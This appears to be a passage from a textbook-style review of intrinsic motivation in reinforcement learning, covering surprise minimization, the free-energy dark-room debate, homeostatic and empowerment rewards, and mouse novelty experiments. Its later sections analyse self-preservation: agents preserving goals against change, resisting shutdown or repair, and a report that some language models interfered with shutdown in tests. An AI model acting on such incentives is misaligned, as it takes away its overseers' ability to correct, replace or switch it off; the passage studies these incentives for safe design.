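Berseth and colleagues expected the method to work only in some environments. In a *stable* environment, the agent stays within a narrow range of states unless it acts with skill and purpose. In an *unstable* one, the states keep changing no matter what it does. To tell them apart, they compared the state entropy of an agent that acts at random, one trained with RND and one trained with SMiRL. In an unstable environment, random actions already produce so much entropy that RND can hardly raise it further, but SMiRL can reduce it far below the random level.

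| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| *Assault* (Atari) | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| *Space Invaders* (Atari) | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| *Carnival* (Atari) | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| *Gravitar* (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

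A clearly negative sum indicates an unstable environment, where SMiRL should do well. The researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, where the sum is not clearly negative. But computing the sum requires training a SMiRL agent first, so it is more useful for explaining SMiRL's performance than for predicting it.

The SMiRL agent's behavior in two of these games matters for the safety of others, because one way to make the surroundings predictable is to get rid of whatever moves. In *Assault* the agent hid on the left and shot ships well, and in *Carnival* it reduced the number of moving objects. A household robot with this reward might learn to lock a door to keep the family out, because that would make its day more predictable.

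### The dark-room objection

Berseth and colleagues took their inspiration from the *free energy principle*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this theory, living things last by keeping the surprisal of their observations, $-\ln p(o)$, low. An organism usually cannot compute that number, because it would have to consider every hidden cause $x$ that could have produced the observation $o$. It can work with a quantity that is never smaller, the *free energy*:

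$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(x)\,\Vert\,p(x\mid o)\big)$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the organism's current guess about the causes. Better perception shrinks the second part, and action can shrink the first by changing what the organism observes. *Predictive processing*, a closely related family of theories, describes the aim as minimizing *prediction error*, the mismatch between what the mind predicts and what it senses.

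Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discussed the best-known objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), revived it. The argument runs:

1. The mind has one basic aim, which is to minimize prediction error.
2. In a dark, silent, empty room nothing changes, so there is almost no prediction error.
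3. Anyone with that one aim should therefore find such a room and stay in it.
4. People and other animals do no such thing, and they find long stays in such places unbearable.

If the second and fourth statements are true and the inference to the third is sound, the mind must have some other aim.

Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, so it is unclear why it would drive out an agent that cares only about prediction error. Sun and Firestone illustrate this objection with a quote from the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

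### Built-in expectations

Friston argues that the dark room is not free of surprise. In the conversation, Friston, Thornton and Clark distinguish the entropy of the signals alone, $H(s)$, from their average surprise under a particular agent's model, $H(s\mid m)$. Suppose a creature gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the remaining 0.99 equally among ten everyday scenes. Its surprise is then 4.6 nats at each moment in the dark and 2.3 nats at each moment among the everyday scenes, so it leaves the dark room even though the room never changes. Cave animals stay in the dark because they have evolved to expect it.

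This works only if the creature keeps its expectation. A SMiRL agent in the same room would refit its estimate until darkness had a probability near 1 and caused almost no surprise. Sun and Firestone make the same point about people: a thirsty person can remove the mismatch between prediction and experience by drinking, or by no longer predicting a drink. Even a prediction such as "I drink when I'm thirsty" can change, since people revise it when they are fasting, on hunger strike or unsure of the water.

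Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that the brain holds some predictions with more confidence than others. An animal keeps expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and this "optimistic" prediction makes it look for food. A hunger striker temporarily holds social or political expectations with more confidence than bodily ones.

Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), adds an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that every bodily expectation comes true. People would still leave. One can add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes to explain this, but a prediction counts as optimistic only because it matches what the person wants, and the theory was supposed to do without wants. Pessimistic predictions raise another difficulty. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight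 may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch, whereas a pure minimizer of prediction error should drink too much to make the prediction true.

The reply explains why the agent would leave the room, but it requires conceding that minimizing surprise does not by itself determine what an agent will do. Thornton, the information theorist, illustrates this with four camera robots at a football ground that all minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper view, one does nothing, one wanders off and ends up in front of a tartan flag, and one recognizes a pink elephant and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot whose model best fits its environment. That is reasonable, but it means that selection explains most of the agent's behavior.

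Engineers can conveniently give these agents goals by setting their expectations. Berseth and colleagues started one Tetris agent's record of past states with a picture of the board they wanted, and the agent built towards it. When they started a robot's record with eight recordings of walking, it learned to walk faster and fell less often than with the SMiRL and task rewards but no recordings, though the designer still has to choose the recordings.

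### The value of future information

An expectation of light explains why a creature leaves the dark, but it doesn't explain why the creature then explores. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) treats these as separate questions. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), answer the second by looking further ahead. An agent that wants to make few errors over a long period should learn about the world now, even if that means more errors for a while. In the mathematics, the agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*:

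$$G = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(x\mid o)\,\Vert\,Q(x))\big]$$

The first term is small when the agent expects to observe what it prefers, since $\tilde p(o)$ is high for preferred observations. The second is minus the expected information gain, so expecting to learn more from a plan lowers its $G$. For example, if looking behind a door would show which of two equally likely possibilities is true, looking lowers $G$ by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, other things being equal.

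It is doubtful that this minus sign follows from minimizing free energy. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) applied the original formula to future observations. The information gain then has a plus sign, so an agent that minimizes the result explores as little as it can. Looking behind the door would now add 0.69 to the quantity being minimized. They showed that the usual formula equals theirs minus the information gain, so the drive to explore is there by construction. All three also co-wrote *Curious Inferences*, which presents this drive as arising naturally. They proposed instead minimizing the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. This objective does produce a drive to explore, but it takes the agent's desires as its starting point.

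*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) adds that, for an agent without preferences, minimizing expected free energy amounts to maximizing information gain only if the agent infers causes exactly and each plan leads to a single observation with certainty. Otherwise, expected free energy also includes a penalty for unpredictable observations, which can work against information gain.

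Seth and colleagues concede that their account may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. Sun and Firestone complain that it doesn't specify whether the time horizon is a day, a lifetime or longer. They also mention a terminally ill patient who takes a long-desired trip, and people who replay a favourite song. The patient has little time left to use anything learned on the trip, and the listeners already know the song. Information gain explains why an agent investigates what it doesn't know, but it gives the agent no reason to leave the dark room once there is nothing left to learn.

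### Choosing whether to seek or avoid surprise

Experiments with artificial agents have reproduced the dark room. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a SMiRL agent that learned to stand still in a maze where nothing else moves. An agent with the opposite reward, $-\ln p_\theta(s)$, found the goal. In a second game, *Butterflies*, the agent scores by catching butterflies that move at random. The surprise-minimizer caught them, since a field without butterflies is more predictable, and the surprise-maximizer avoided them.

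Hugessen and colleagues therefore built an agent that chooses the sign of its reward at the start of each episode. It chooses between the two signs much as the doctor with the count-based bonus chose between two drugs. To score a choice, it compares the entropy $H$ of the states in that episode with the entropy $H_{\text{rand}}$ that a random agent produces:

$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|$$

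If entropy is 10 under random play, 4 when the agent minimizes it and 12 when the agent maximizes it, the scores are 0.6 for minimizing and 0.2 for maximizing, so the agent settles on minimizing. A random agent does not respond to what it observes, so Hugessen and colleagues treat a large difference from its entropy, in either direction, as a sign of control.

The adaptive agent chose to maximize surprise in the maze, where it reliably found the goal, and to minimize it in Tetris, where it survived to the 200-step limit. On a large *Butterflies* map (32 by 32 squares), it minimized surprise and caught more than half the butterflies. On a small map (10 by 10), it learned to avoid them. A random agent already catches most of the butterflies there, so avoiding them changes the entropy about as much as catching the rest. The agent's behavior also changed with the number of butterflies on the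 large map. It caught almost all of them when there were very few, kept switching between maximizing and minimizing surprise when there were somewhat more, and avoided them when there were many. The task was the same throughout, so the score reflects how much the agent can change the entropy, whether or not the change is useful.

Results were mixed on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. The adaptive agent matched an agent trained on the game's own points in *Freeway* and did similarly well in *Breakout*. In *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*, the agent trained on points ended up with about the same entropy as a random one, so neither raising nor lowering entropy leads towards good play. The full version of *Space Invaders* counts as unstable by Berseth and colleagues' measure, so a large entropy gap evidently doesn't guarantee that closing it helps.

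On a physical robot, the agent has to measure the random level first, which the robot on its ledge might not survive. The agent also keeps one sign for a whole episode, so it cannot become cautious when a danger appears halfway through.

### One reward for both

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object that switching the sign changes what the agent is learning to maximize even when the world stays the same. Their method, PRIME, aims at a single reward for both cases:

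$$r = I - \lambda H$$

$I$ is the information the agent expects to gain from an action, and $H$ is the randomness that would remain even if it knew the rules of the world perfectly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, trying an untested door that is equally likely to always open or never open is worth 0.69 the first time and 0 afterwards. Tossing a coin known to be fair is worth $-0.35$ every time. Such an agent explores what it can learn and then prefers predictable places, so it would turn away from the noisy screen once it knew the dots were random.

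They tested a simplified version, which replaces $I$ with a count-based bonus, on the small *Butterflies* and maze tasks. The maze column gives the agent's best success rate at reaching the exit over 20 successive episodes, averaged over 15 training runs.

| Agent | Butterflies per episode | Maze, best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement among several models | 1.72 | 100% |
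| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task's points | 4.11 | 93% |

PRIME did well on both tasks, but so did RND, an ordinary novelty bonus. SMiRL's low *Butterflies* score may be partly due to short training. The agents trained for 250,000 steps on that task, while those in Hugessen and colleagues' experiments trained for 10 million. Furutanpey and Dustdar did not compare PRIME with the adaptive agent.

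The experiment also hardly tests the idea that avoiding surprise emerges once learning is complete. The penalty for randomness was zero in 70% of training batches in *Butterflies* and 94% in the maze. PRIME caught butterflies mainly because its count included the number left, so each catch led to a new set of states. In the maze, its success rate had fallen to 4% by the end of training, and the other agents without task rewards also stopped reaching the exit, because none of them had a reason to take the route once it was familiar.

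## What it means for an agent to preserve itself

None of the rewards described so far includes the agent's survival. Novelty bonuses sent robots off a cliff, and in Doom the surprise-minimizing agents learned to die quickly. A designer could put survival into the reward directly, but would first have to decide what should survive. Researchers have studied self-preservation as keeping the body's condition within limits, keeping options open, and keeping goals unchanged. An agent can preserve some of these while losing others. A robot locked in a cupboard with its charger has a full battery and the same goals as yesterday, but it can do almost nothing. If an engineer then lets it out and replaces its delivery task with a cleaning task, it has plenty of options again, but a different goal.

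### Keeping the body in range

Animals stay alive by holding quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar close to certain values, a process known as *homeostasis*. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a reward. Each internal variable $h_i$ has an ideal value, its *setpoint* $h_i^*$. The *drive* measures how far the whole body is from its setpoints, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

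$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

$H_t$ stands for all the internal variables at time $t$. Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with $n > m > 1$, which makes the drive grow faster the further the body is from its setpoints. For a robot whose only internal variable is its battery charge, with a setpoint of 100%, $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ make the drive the square of the missing charge.

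| Charge | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 20% to 30% | 6,400 | 4,900 | 1,500 |
| from 80% to 90% | 400 | 100 | 300 |

The same amount of charge is worth five times as much when the battery is low. With $n = m = 1$, it would be worth 10 points in both cases.

The curve also makes the robot cautious. At 50% charge, a guaranteed gain of 10 percentage points earns 900, while an even chance of gaining 20 points or nothing earns 800 on average. An urgent need reduces the value of meeting other needs. If the motor is 50 degrees too hot, charging from 80% to 90% earns about 30 instead of 300, so the robot has more reason to cool down first.

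Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximizes this reward also minimizes its deviations from the setpoints, provided it discounts the future. The reason is visible when the rewards are added up:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive $D(H_0)$, so it can gain only by keeping later drives small. Without discounting, a later recharge cancels out any loss of charge. A robot that lets its battery fall to 1% and then refills it gets the same total reward as one that never drops below 90%.

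An agent with this reward can learn to act before anything goes wrong. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an older experiment in which animals were given the same cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and had disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agent learned the same response.

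It is harder to explain how an agent could learn that extreme states are bad without visiting them. An animal whose temperature passes 45°C does not recover, so it cannot learn from the experience. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started with no knowledge and could raise or lower one internal variable by one unit at a time. The variable began 30 units from its setpoint. To move it much further away, the agent had to make a long run of bad choices, and whenever it returned to states it had visited before, it had already learned to avoid some of those choices. Over a million steps, one agent never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the greatest deviation was 61 units.

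Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals could learn to avoid extreme states without experiencing them. But if 50 units had been fatal, at least one of those agents would have died. This learning also protects an agent only if the variable changes in small steps, and a robot on a ledge can go from undamaged to wrecked in a single step.

The agent also has to judge its own condition correctly. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. They infer that the brain uses taste to estimate how much a meal or drink will help, and that saccharin is attractive because it tastes as if it contained calories. Their proof holds only while such estimates are right on average. A robot with a faulty battery gauge would earn rewards for readings that do not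 match its actual charge.

### Other tasks and other agents

Most robots also have a job to do. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives each internal variable an acceptable range in place of a single ideal value, and subtracts a cost for leaving it:

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, c_H$$

Here $c_H$ is the penalty for being out of range and $\lambda$ is its weight. Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting the penalty may prevent success at the task from making up for severe internal damage. Subtraction alone cannot guarantee that, because if the worst possible damage subtracts 50 points, a task worth 60 points still outweighs it.

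The same review proposes that the internal state should also control how randomly the agent acts, but does not specify whether greater need should make it act more or less randomly. A robot with a low battery could stick to the charger it knows, or search more widely because it needs a new one. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with several needs often has to do both. An animal that has found water but no food must keep returning to the water while it explores for food.

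An agent that keeps itself healthy may do nothing for others, even when it can observe their need, unless its reward also depends on their condition. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated an agent that holds the food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner who has no other supply. When the agent's drive covered only its own energy, it rarely shared, even when it could observe the partner's energy. It shared when the partner's drive was added to its own at half weight.

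### Keeping options open

Homeostatic reward requires a list of the variables that matter, and the robot in the cupboard scores perfectly on its battery. A more general approach is to reward the agent for being able to do things. *Empowerment* (2013) starts from the observation that people generally think it better to be rich, healthy and free, even when they have no particular plan that requires it. *Empowerment* measures this as the influence an agent's actions can have on what it later observes:

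$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

The *mutual information* $I(A;S'\mid s)$ is the number of bits that the agent's action $A$, which can also be a sequence of moves, reveals about the resulting observation $S'$. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows why the maximum matters with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks among all 100 evenly, its choice reveals almost nothing about the outcome. The maximum is reached when the agent picks the one different action half the time, so its empowerment is one bit, which corresponds to two distinct options.

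*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains that when the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. On an open floor, the walking robot with its four moves can reach four positions in one move and nine in exactly two, so its empowerment is 2 bits for one move and about 3.2 bits for two. The wrecked robot at the foot of the ledge can only lie still, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$.

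On the ledge, the robot's empowerment depends on how many moves ahead the agent looks. One move can take the robot to three safe positions or over the edge. That makes four outcomes, or 2 bits, the same as on the open floor, because the measure counts the fall as one of the options. Over two moves, the robot can reach six safe positions or the bottom, which makes seven outcomes, or 2.8 bits. This is lower than on the open floor because a fallen robot has no second move. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment would not step off the ledge even with the one-move measure, because the state after the fall has 0 bits of empowerment, less than the alternatives.

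Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent can have a great deal of it and do very little. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, instead reward the variety of what the agent actually does. Under their *maximum occupancy principle*, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\alpha\, H(A\mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

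$H(A\mid s_t)$ is the policy entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its choices evenly over many actions. $H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the uncertainty about the next state. The action weight $\alpha$ and the state weight $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts. Death has value zero because a dead agent can only stay dead and its next state is always the same, so both entropies are zero. The agent therefore has a reason to eat and to avoid predators, although its reward has no term for either.

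### A fatal action once in a thousand steps

How safe is such an agent? Let the action weight be 1, the state weight 0 and the discount factor 0.9. The agent lives in a single state with three actions. Two of them return it to the same state, and the third kills it. For the best policy, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' equations give

$$V = \ln\big(2e^{0.9V} + e^{0}\big) \approx 6.94$$

where each action contributes $e$ to the power of the discounted value of where it leads. The probability of an action is its share of the sum in the brackets. For the fatal action, this is $1/e^{6.94} \approx 0.00097$, or about once in 1,000 steps. The agent has only a 38% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

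The agent has full information about which action is fatal but still takes it with a small probability. An action with probability $p$ adds $-p \ln p$ to the entropy, which is large compared with $p$ when $p$ is very small. A tiny chance of dying therefore adds more entropy than the agent can expect to lose by dying early. An agent that ruled out the fatal action would have a value of 6.93, slightly less than this agent's 6.94.

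The risk depends heavily on how much the agent has to lose.

| Discount factor | Harmless actions | Value of being alive | Chance of the fatal action, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.94 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 13.9 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.99 | 2 | 69.3 | about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that took a billion steps a second for the age of the universe would have only about one chance in 3,000 of dying. A far-sighted agent with many options is therefore extremely careful, while one that is short-sighted or has few options is less careful. None of these agents reduces the risk to zero, so a designer who needs zero risk has to remove the fatal action from the agent's available actions.

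The fear of death in this example also comes from the designer. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, argues that the way the theory divides the world into actions and states already contains a survival instinct. The three-action example depends heavily on this division. If the designer's model lets the dead agent keep choosing among three commands that do nothing, its policy entropy can be as high as a living agent's. The living and dead states then both have a value of 11, and the best policy takes the fatal action one time in three. Empowerment avoids this problem because it counts distinct outcomes rather than distinct commands.

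### Survival and exploration in simulated worlds

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Every step uses one unit of energy. An agent can store up to 100 units and dies when it runs out. The researchers compared the occupancy agent with one that maximizes food and one that moves at random. The food-maximizer took just enough random actions to live about as long as the occupancy agent.

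The random walker starved before it had seen much. The food-maximizer spent most of its time near one food source. The occupancy agent stored energy and visited every square in all four rooms unless each meal gave very little energy. When its energy was low, it went almost straight to the food. An agent that maximized empowerment moved back and forth between the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places, and the food.

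The matched lifetimes make this good evidence that an agent can explore more without dying sooner. But the agents knew from the start how the world worked, including where the food was and what zero energy meant, so the occupancy agent moved widely through the world but had nothing to discover there.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, removed part of that knowledge. Their agents live on a grid of 25 squares with food sources in opposite corners, and can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. The occupancy agent switched between the two sources, depending on its energy and on how likely it believed each was to have food. A second agent, which minimized expected free energy and preferred only to avoid running out of energy, mostly stayed near one source. So did a third, which maximized empowerment. Staying there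 served both agents' objectives, because at the source they could learn whether there was food and control their energy.

Unlike those two experiments, *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tests agents that have to discover what kills them. It put them in a small world with solid ground, slippery ice and deadly lava, where each agent first had to get through a narrow gap between walls and lava. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most squares over 10,000 steps, but it often died because it kept trying to predict whether it would slip on the ice and slid into the lava. In theory its interest should fade once it knows the odds of slipping, but by then it may have slipped many times. The agent that sought empowerment stayed on its starting square throughout and never died.

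Adding the two rewards together worked better. The agent explored most of the world and avoided the ice once it recognized that it had no control there, so it made more discoveries per death than with information gain alone. The advantage was smaller when Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the test with an agent that had to learn from images. Discoveries per death is also a suitable measure only for agents that can die more than once. For a robot with one life, the relevant measure is how likely it is to die before it has learned about the lava. Adding empowerment to the reward can help only after the agent has learned enough to recognize which places take away its control.

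Keeping control can also stop an agent from learning something important. In Viteri and colleagues' alarm example, every policy that maximizes empowerment skips the inspection and plays with the display, because pressing buttons changes the digits. In a separate example with five states, the best occupancy policy checks an unknown fact only a third of the time. An agent also faces a formal limit on how far it can influence its observations and be changed by them at the same time.

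### Keeping goals unchanged

An agent can keep its body and its options and still stop doing what it was built to do. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their goals unless their designers take specific steps to prevent it. He represents a goal as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The argument runs:

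1. The system chooses the actions that it expects to do most for its present goal.
2. A change to the goal would affect everything it does afterwards.
3. A later version with a different goal would usually do less for the present one, or even work against it.
4. So the system rates the change as bad and acts to prevent it.

A system does not need to be attached to its goals to preserve them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. Few changes could be worse by the standards of its original goal.

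He also listed exceptions. A system might delete part of a utility function that takes up too much memory, or adopt a desire for revenge, even if retaliating would harm it, and reveal that desire to deter attackers. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a system may accept a new goal if the alternative is worse. Suppose a chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games. Reprogramming it to play checkers half the time would leave 500 chess games, so it has a reason to resist. But if it would otherwise be scrapped, it has a reason to accept the change, because 500 games are better than none.

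### Which agents change their own goals

Omohundro's argument assumes that the system judges the future by its present goal and foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when either assumption fails. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1.

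Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by playing well, with a discount factor of 0.9, and would stop playing properly after the change. The table shows how three kinds of agent rate the two choices.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act later on | Leave the goal alone | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
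| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because the new function assigns maximum utility to every future. The ignorant agent sees no difference because it assumes it will keep playing well either way, so it might ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its successor will neglect chess, so it keeps its current goal. Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its utility function, every policy it switches to will also be optimal by that function. Such an agent therefore needs no special penalty for modifying itself.

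Of these three agents, only the realistic one preserves its goals. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It does not rule out other ways of cheating, such as tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. It also covers only changes the agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist correction by its designers for the same reason, but their model does not include changes made by designers. The theorem also does not imply that agents resist ordinary training. In this model, a Q-learning agent follows one fixed rule for turning experience into actions, so its learning does not count as self-modification.

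The realistic design has another drawback for a learning agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring, because exploratory actions usually lower the reward it expects by its current beliefs. It may do this even if those beliefs are wrong and exploration would have corrected them. If its designers meant it to learn its goals gradually, it may likewise stop learning and keep its current goals, even if they are mistaken.

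### Paying an agent to persist

A common objection to building self-preservation into machines is that an agent rewarded for staying in operation has a reason to avoid being switched off. The objection is clearly right about an agent that has finished its work. Suppose a robot has made its last delivery and can earn nothing more, so it loses nothing by being switched off. If it also gets a bonus of 0.01 points for every step it remains in operation, with a discount factor of 0.99, its future is worth 1 point. It then gains from any action that keeps people away from the switch and reduces its reward by less than 1 point.

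An agent that still has work to do has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a bonus for surviving. Omohundro's chess robot gets no reward for staying on, but it can't play chess when it is off. If an agent would otherwise earn 1 point per step indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.95, shutting it down costs it 20 points of discounted future reward. A survival bonus of half a point per step would raise that loss to 30. With or without the bonus, the agent will act on this reason only if it can foresee the shutdown and do something about it. In tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, although researchers disagree about why.

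The occupancy agent shows the difficulty most clearly. If switching it off leaves it with nothing further to do, shutdown has the same value as death, which is zero. If an action that lets an operator reach the switch replaces the fatal action in the earlier example, the agent allows the shutdown about once in 1,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.9, and practically never at 0.99. Making the agent more far-sighted therefore makes it avoid shutdown as well as dangerous ledges.

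Under homeostatic reward, if rewards simply stop at shutdown, a robot would resist being switched off when its battery is low and favor it when its battery is full. A robot with 20% charge that is one step from a full recharge would lose 6,400 points by being switched off. If a fully charged robot drains by 10 percentage points and recharges on alternate steps, its future rewards at a discount factor of 0.9 are worth about −53, slightly less than the zero it would get if switched off.

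A designer could try to cancel the incentive by giving the agent, at shutdown, exactly the reward it would otherwise have received. The agent with 20 points to lose would still have a reason to resist shutdown if it were given 19 points, and would have a reason to get itself switched off if it were given 21. The right amount also changes whenever the agent's expected future reward changes.

Penalizing damage gives an agent less incentive to avoid being switched off than rewarding it for time in operation. Suppose the delivery robot loses 100 points if it breaks and gets no bonus for running. While it has deliveries left, it has a reason to avoid the off switch, because it can still earn points from them. After its last delivery, it still keeps away from the ledge but has no reason to avoid the switch. The designer also has to define damage carefully. If the robot loses points whenever a part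 comes off, it has a reason to avoid the engineer who comes to replace its worn wheels.

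## When something new is a promise and when it is a threat

A novelty bonus makes every unfamiliar object attractive to an agent, while SMiRL's reward makes it unattractive. Animals respond less uniformly. A mouse that finds a strange object in a familiar place may walk up to it, keep away, or sniff it and run, and two mice in the same arena may do opposite things. Both can be behaving sensibly, because an unfamiliar object could mean food or a predator, and the right response depends on what the animal expects and how much weight it gives to the worst outcomes.

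### The average of the worst cases

Suppose that approaching an object gains 1 point with probability 0.95 and loses 10 points with probability 0.05. The average outcome is $0.95 - 0.5 = +0.45$, and staying away is worth 0, so an agent that maximizes its average outcome approaches. A more cautious agent might maximize *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

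$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du$$

Here $q(u)$ is the outcome at position $u$ when all cases stand in order from worst to best. With $\alpha = 0.1$, half of the worst tenth are losses and the other half are gains, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{0.05 \times (-10) + 0.05 \times 1}{0.1} = -4.5$$

and the agent stays away. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average. At 0.05 or below it is −10, because the agent considers only the losses. The two choices are equally good at $\alpha = 0.55$.

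Agents can also disagree because they hold different beliefs. An agent that cares only about the average will stay away if it thinks the chance of a loss is above 1 in 11. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cautious agent in effect counts the loss as ten times as likely as it is, so its −4.5 equals the ordinary average for an agent that puts the chance of a loss at one half. An observer who saw both agents refuse could not tell which was risk-averse and which was pessimistic.

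### Twenty-six mice

Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, filmed mice in a square arena 60 cm across. Each mouse spent two days getting used to the empty arena and then found a new object near one corner, usually made of toy bricks. In the first ten minutes, all 26 mice approached it nose first, with their tails pointing away. Later some exposed their tails to the object, and others never did. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day predicted how much time it spent there over the next three days (correlations of 0.66 to 0.87). Time spent in the same corner before the object was there did not, so the mice differed in their response to the object, not just in how much they liked corners.

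In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) called the tail-behind visits cautious and the tail-exposed visits confident, and sorted the mice into three groups.

| Group | Mice | Visits to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | cautious, then confident; frequent at first, rarer later |
| Intermediate | 5 | cautious, then confident, with no later decline |
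| Timid | 9 | cautious throughout, usually rarer later |

The object was harmless and contained no food, so Shen and Dayan modelled each mouse as an agent that weighs a hoped-for reward against an imagined predator.

### The nest and the object

The modelled agent starts at a *nest*, which stands for anywhere away from the object. It can stay there or make a cautious or confident visit lasting two, three or four steps (0.75 to 3.75 seconds of real time). It believes a predator might detect it during a visit, in which case it would either escape or die. Death is more likely on a confident visit, but a confident visit also yields more exploration reward.

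The agent's *hazard function* gives its estimated probability of detection on a visit of $\tau$ steps:

$$h_\tau = h_{\tau-1} + (1-h_{\tau-1})\,\mu_\tau, \qquad h_1 = 0$$

where $\mu_\tau$ is the extra risk it attributes to step $\tau$. The estimate can only rise during a visit, since a predator has had longer to notice the animal, and it starts again from zero after a return to the nest. This gives the agent a reason to make many short visits instead of one long one, as the mice did.

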